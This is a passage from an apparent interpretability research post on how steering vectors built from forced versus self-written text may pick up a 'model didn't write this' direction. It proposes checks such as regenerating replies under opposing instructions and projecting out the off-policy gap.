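The model could mark forced text either by recalling an intention or by estimating a probability, so which process it uses matters less for building vectors. Suppose r is a direction that marks text as foreign, meaning unlike what the model would have written, and the two sides of a contrast activate it with strengths s and t. The difference of means then includes (s − t)r, which may be one source of the fit term in the toy model. This term cancels only if both sets of text seem equally foreign. In the dark matter example, a forced refusal is much more foreign than a forced acceptance, so most of r would remain in the vector.

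Some methods have this imbalance by design. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method for personalising writing style that averages activations over a supplied answer and over an answer the model generated, then subtracts one average from the other. The paper treats the result as a style vector, but the vector could also contain a general signal that the model did not write the text. The method builds a separate vector for each group of examples, so a component shared by all of these vectors would be some evidence of such a signal.

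Forced text may also change how a model represents other information. G. and Lindsey gave the same chat model conversations in the same format, containing either its own replies or those of a small Qwen model. For both surprise and entropy, the direction that tracked the quantity in the model's own replies was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracked it in Qwen's. The texts differed in quality and style as well as authorship, but the result suggests that a direction found in forced text may not be the one the model uses when it writes its own.

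The simplest precaution is to build the vector a second time from replies the model writes under opposing instructions, as Herbster and colleagues did, and compare the two vectors. The researcher should keep the instruction that produced each reply in place while reading the activations. The Llama model wrote "Haggis is" itself, yet the phrase was associated with higher entropy after a different request, so removing the instruction could bring the mismatch back.

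If a study needs forced text, the researcher can have the target model rewrite both replies in its own style and check that their formatting is identical. This should remove some of the cues that help models notice forced text. Rewriting will not remove a conflict with the model's preferences, so the two replies should also have similar answer mass, the total probability of the ways to express an answer.

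The researcher can then measure the remaining mismatch by averaging the off-policy gap, the difference between activations on supplied and natural replies, over many prompts. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* uses this average, m, to train models, but a researcher could also use it to check a steering vector v. The prompts should be unrelated to the target behaviour, and the supplied replies should come from the same source as the text used to build v. The researcher would remove the part of v along m and steer with the remainder, v′.

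With a cosine similarity of 0.6 between v and m, the removed part would account for 36% of the squared length of v. If v′ steers as well as v, the mismatch was not needed. If it steers less well, the cause is less clear, because m also contains differences in style and content and may overlap with the behaviour.

A behavioural test could help in that case. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes how Ackerman and colleagues found a vector in a small Llama chat model that could make the model claim or deny having written a text. A researcher could add a refusal vector while the model reads harmless text, then ask the model whether it wrote the text. If the refusal vector changes the answer more than random vectors of the same length do, it probably carries information about authorship as well as refusal.
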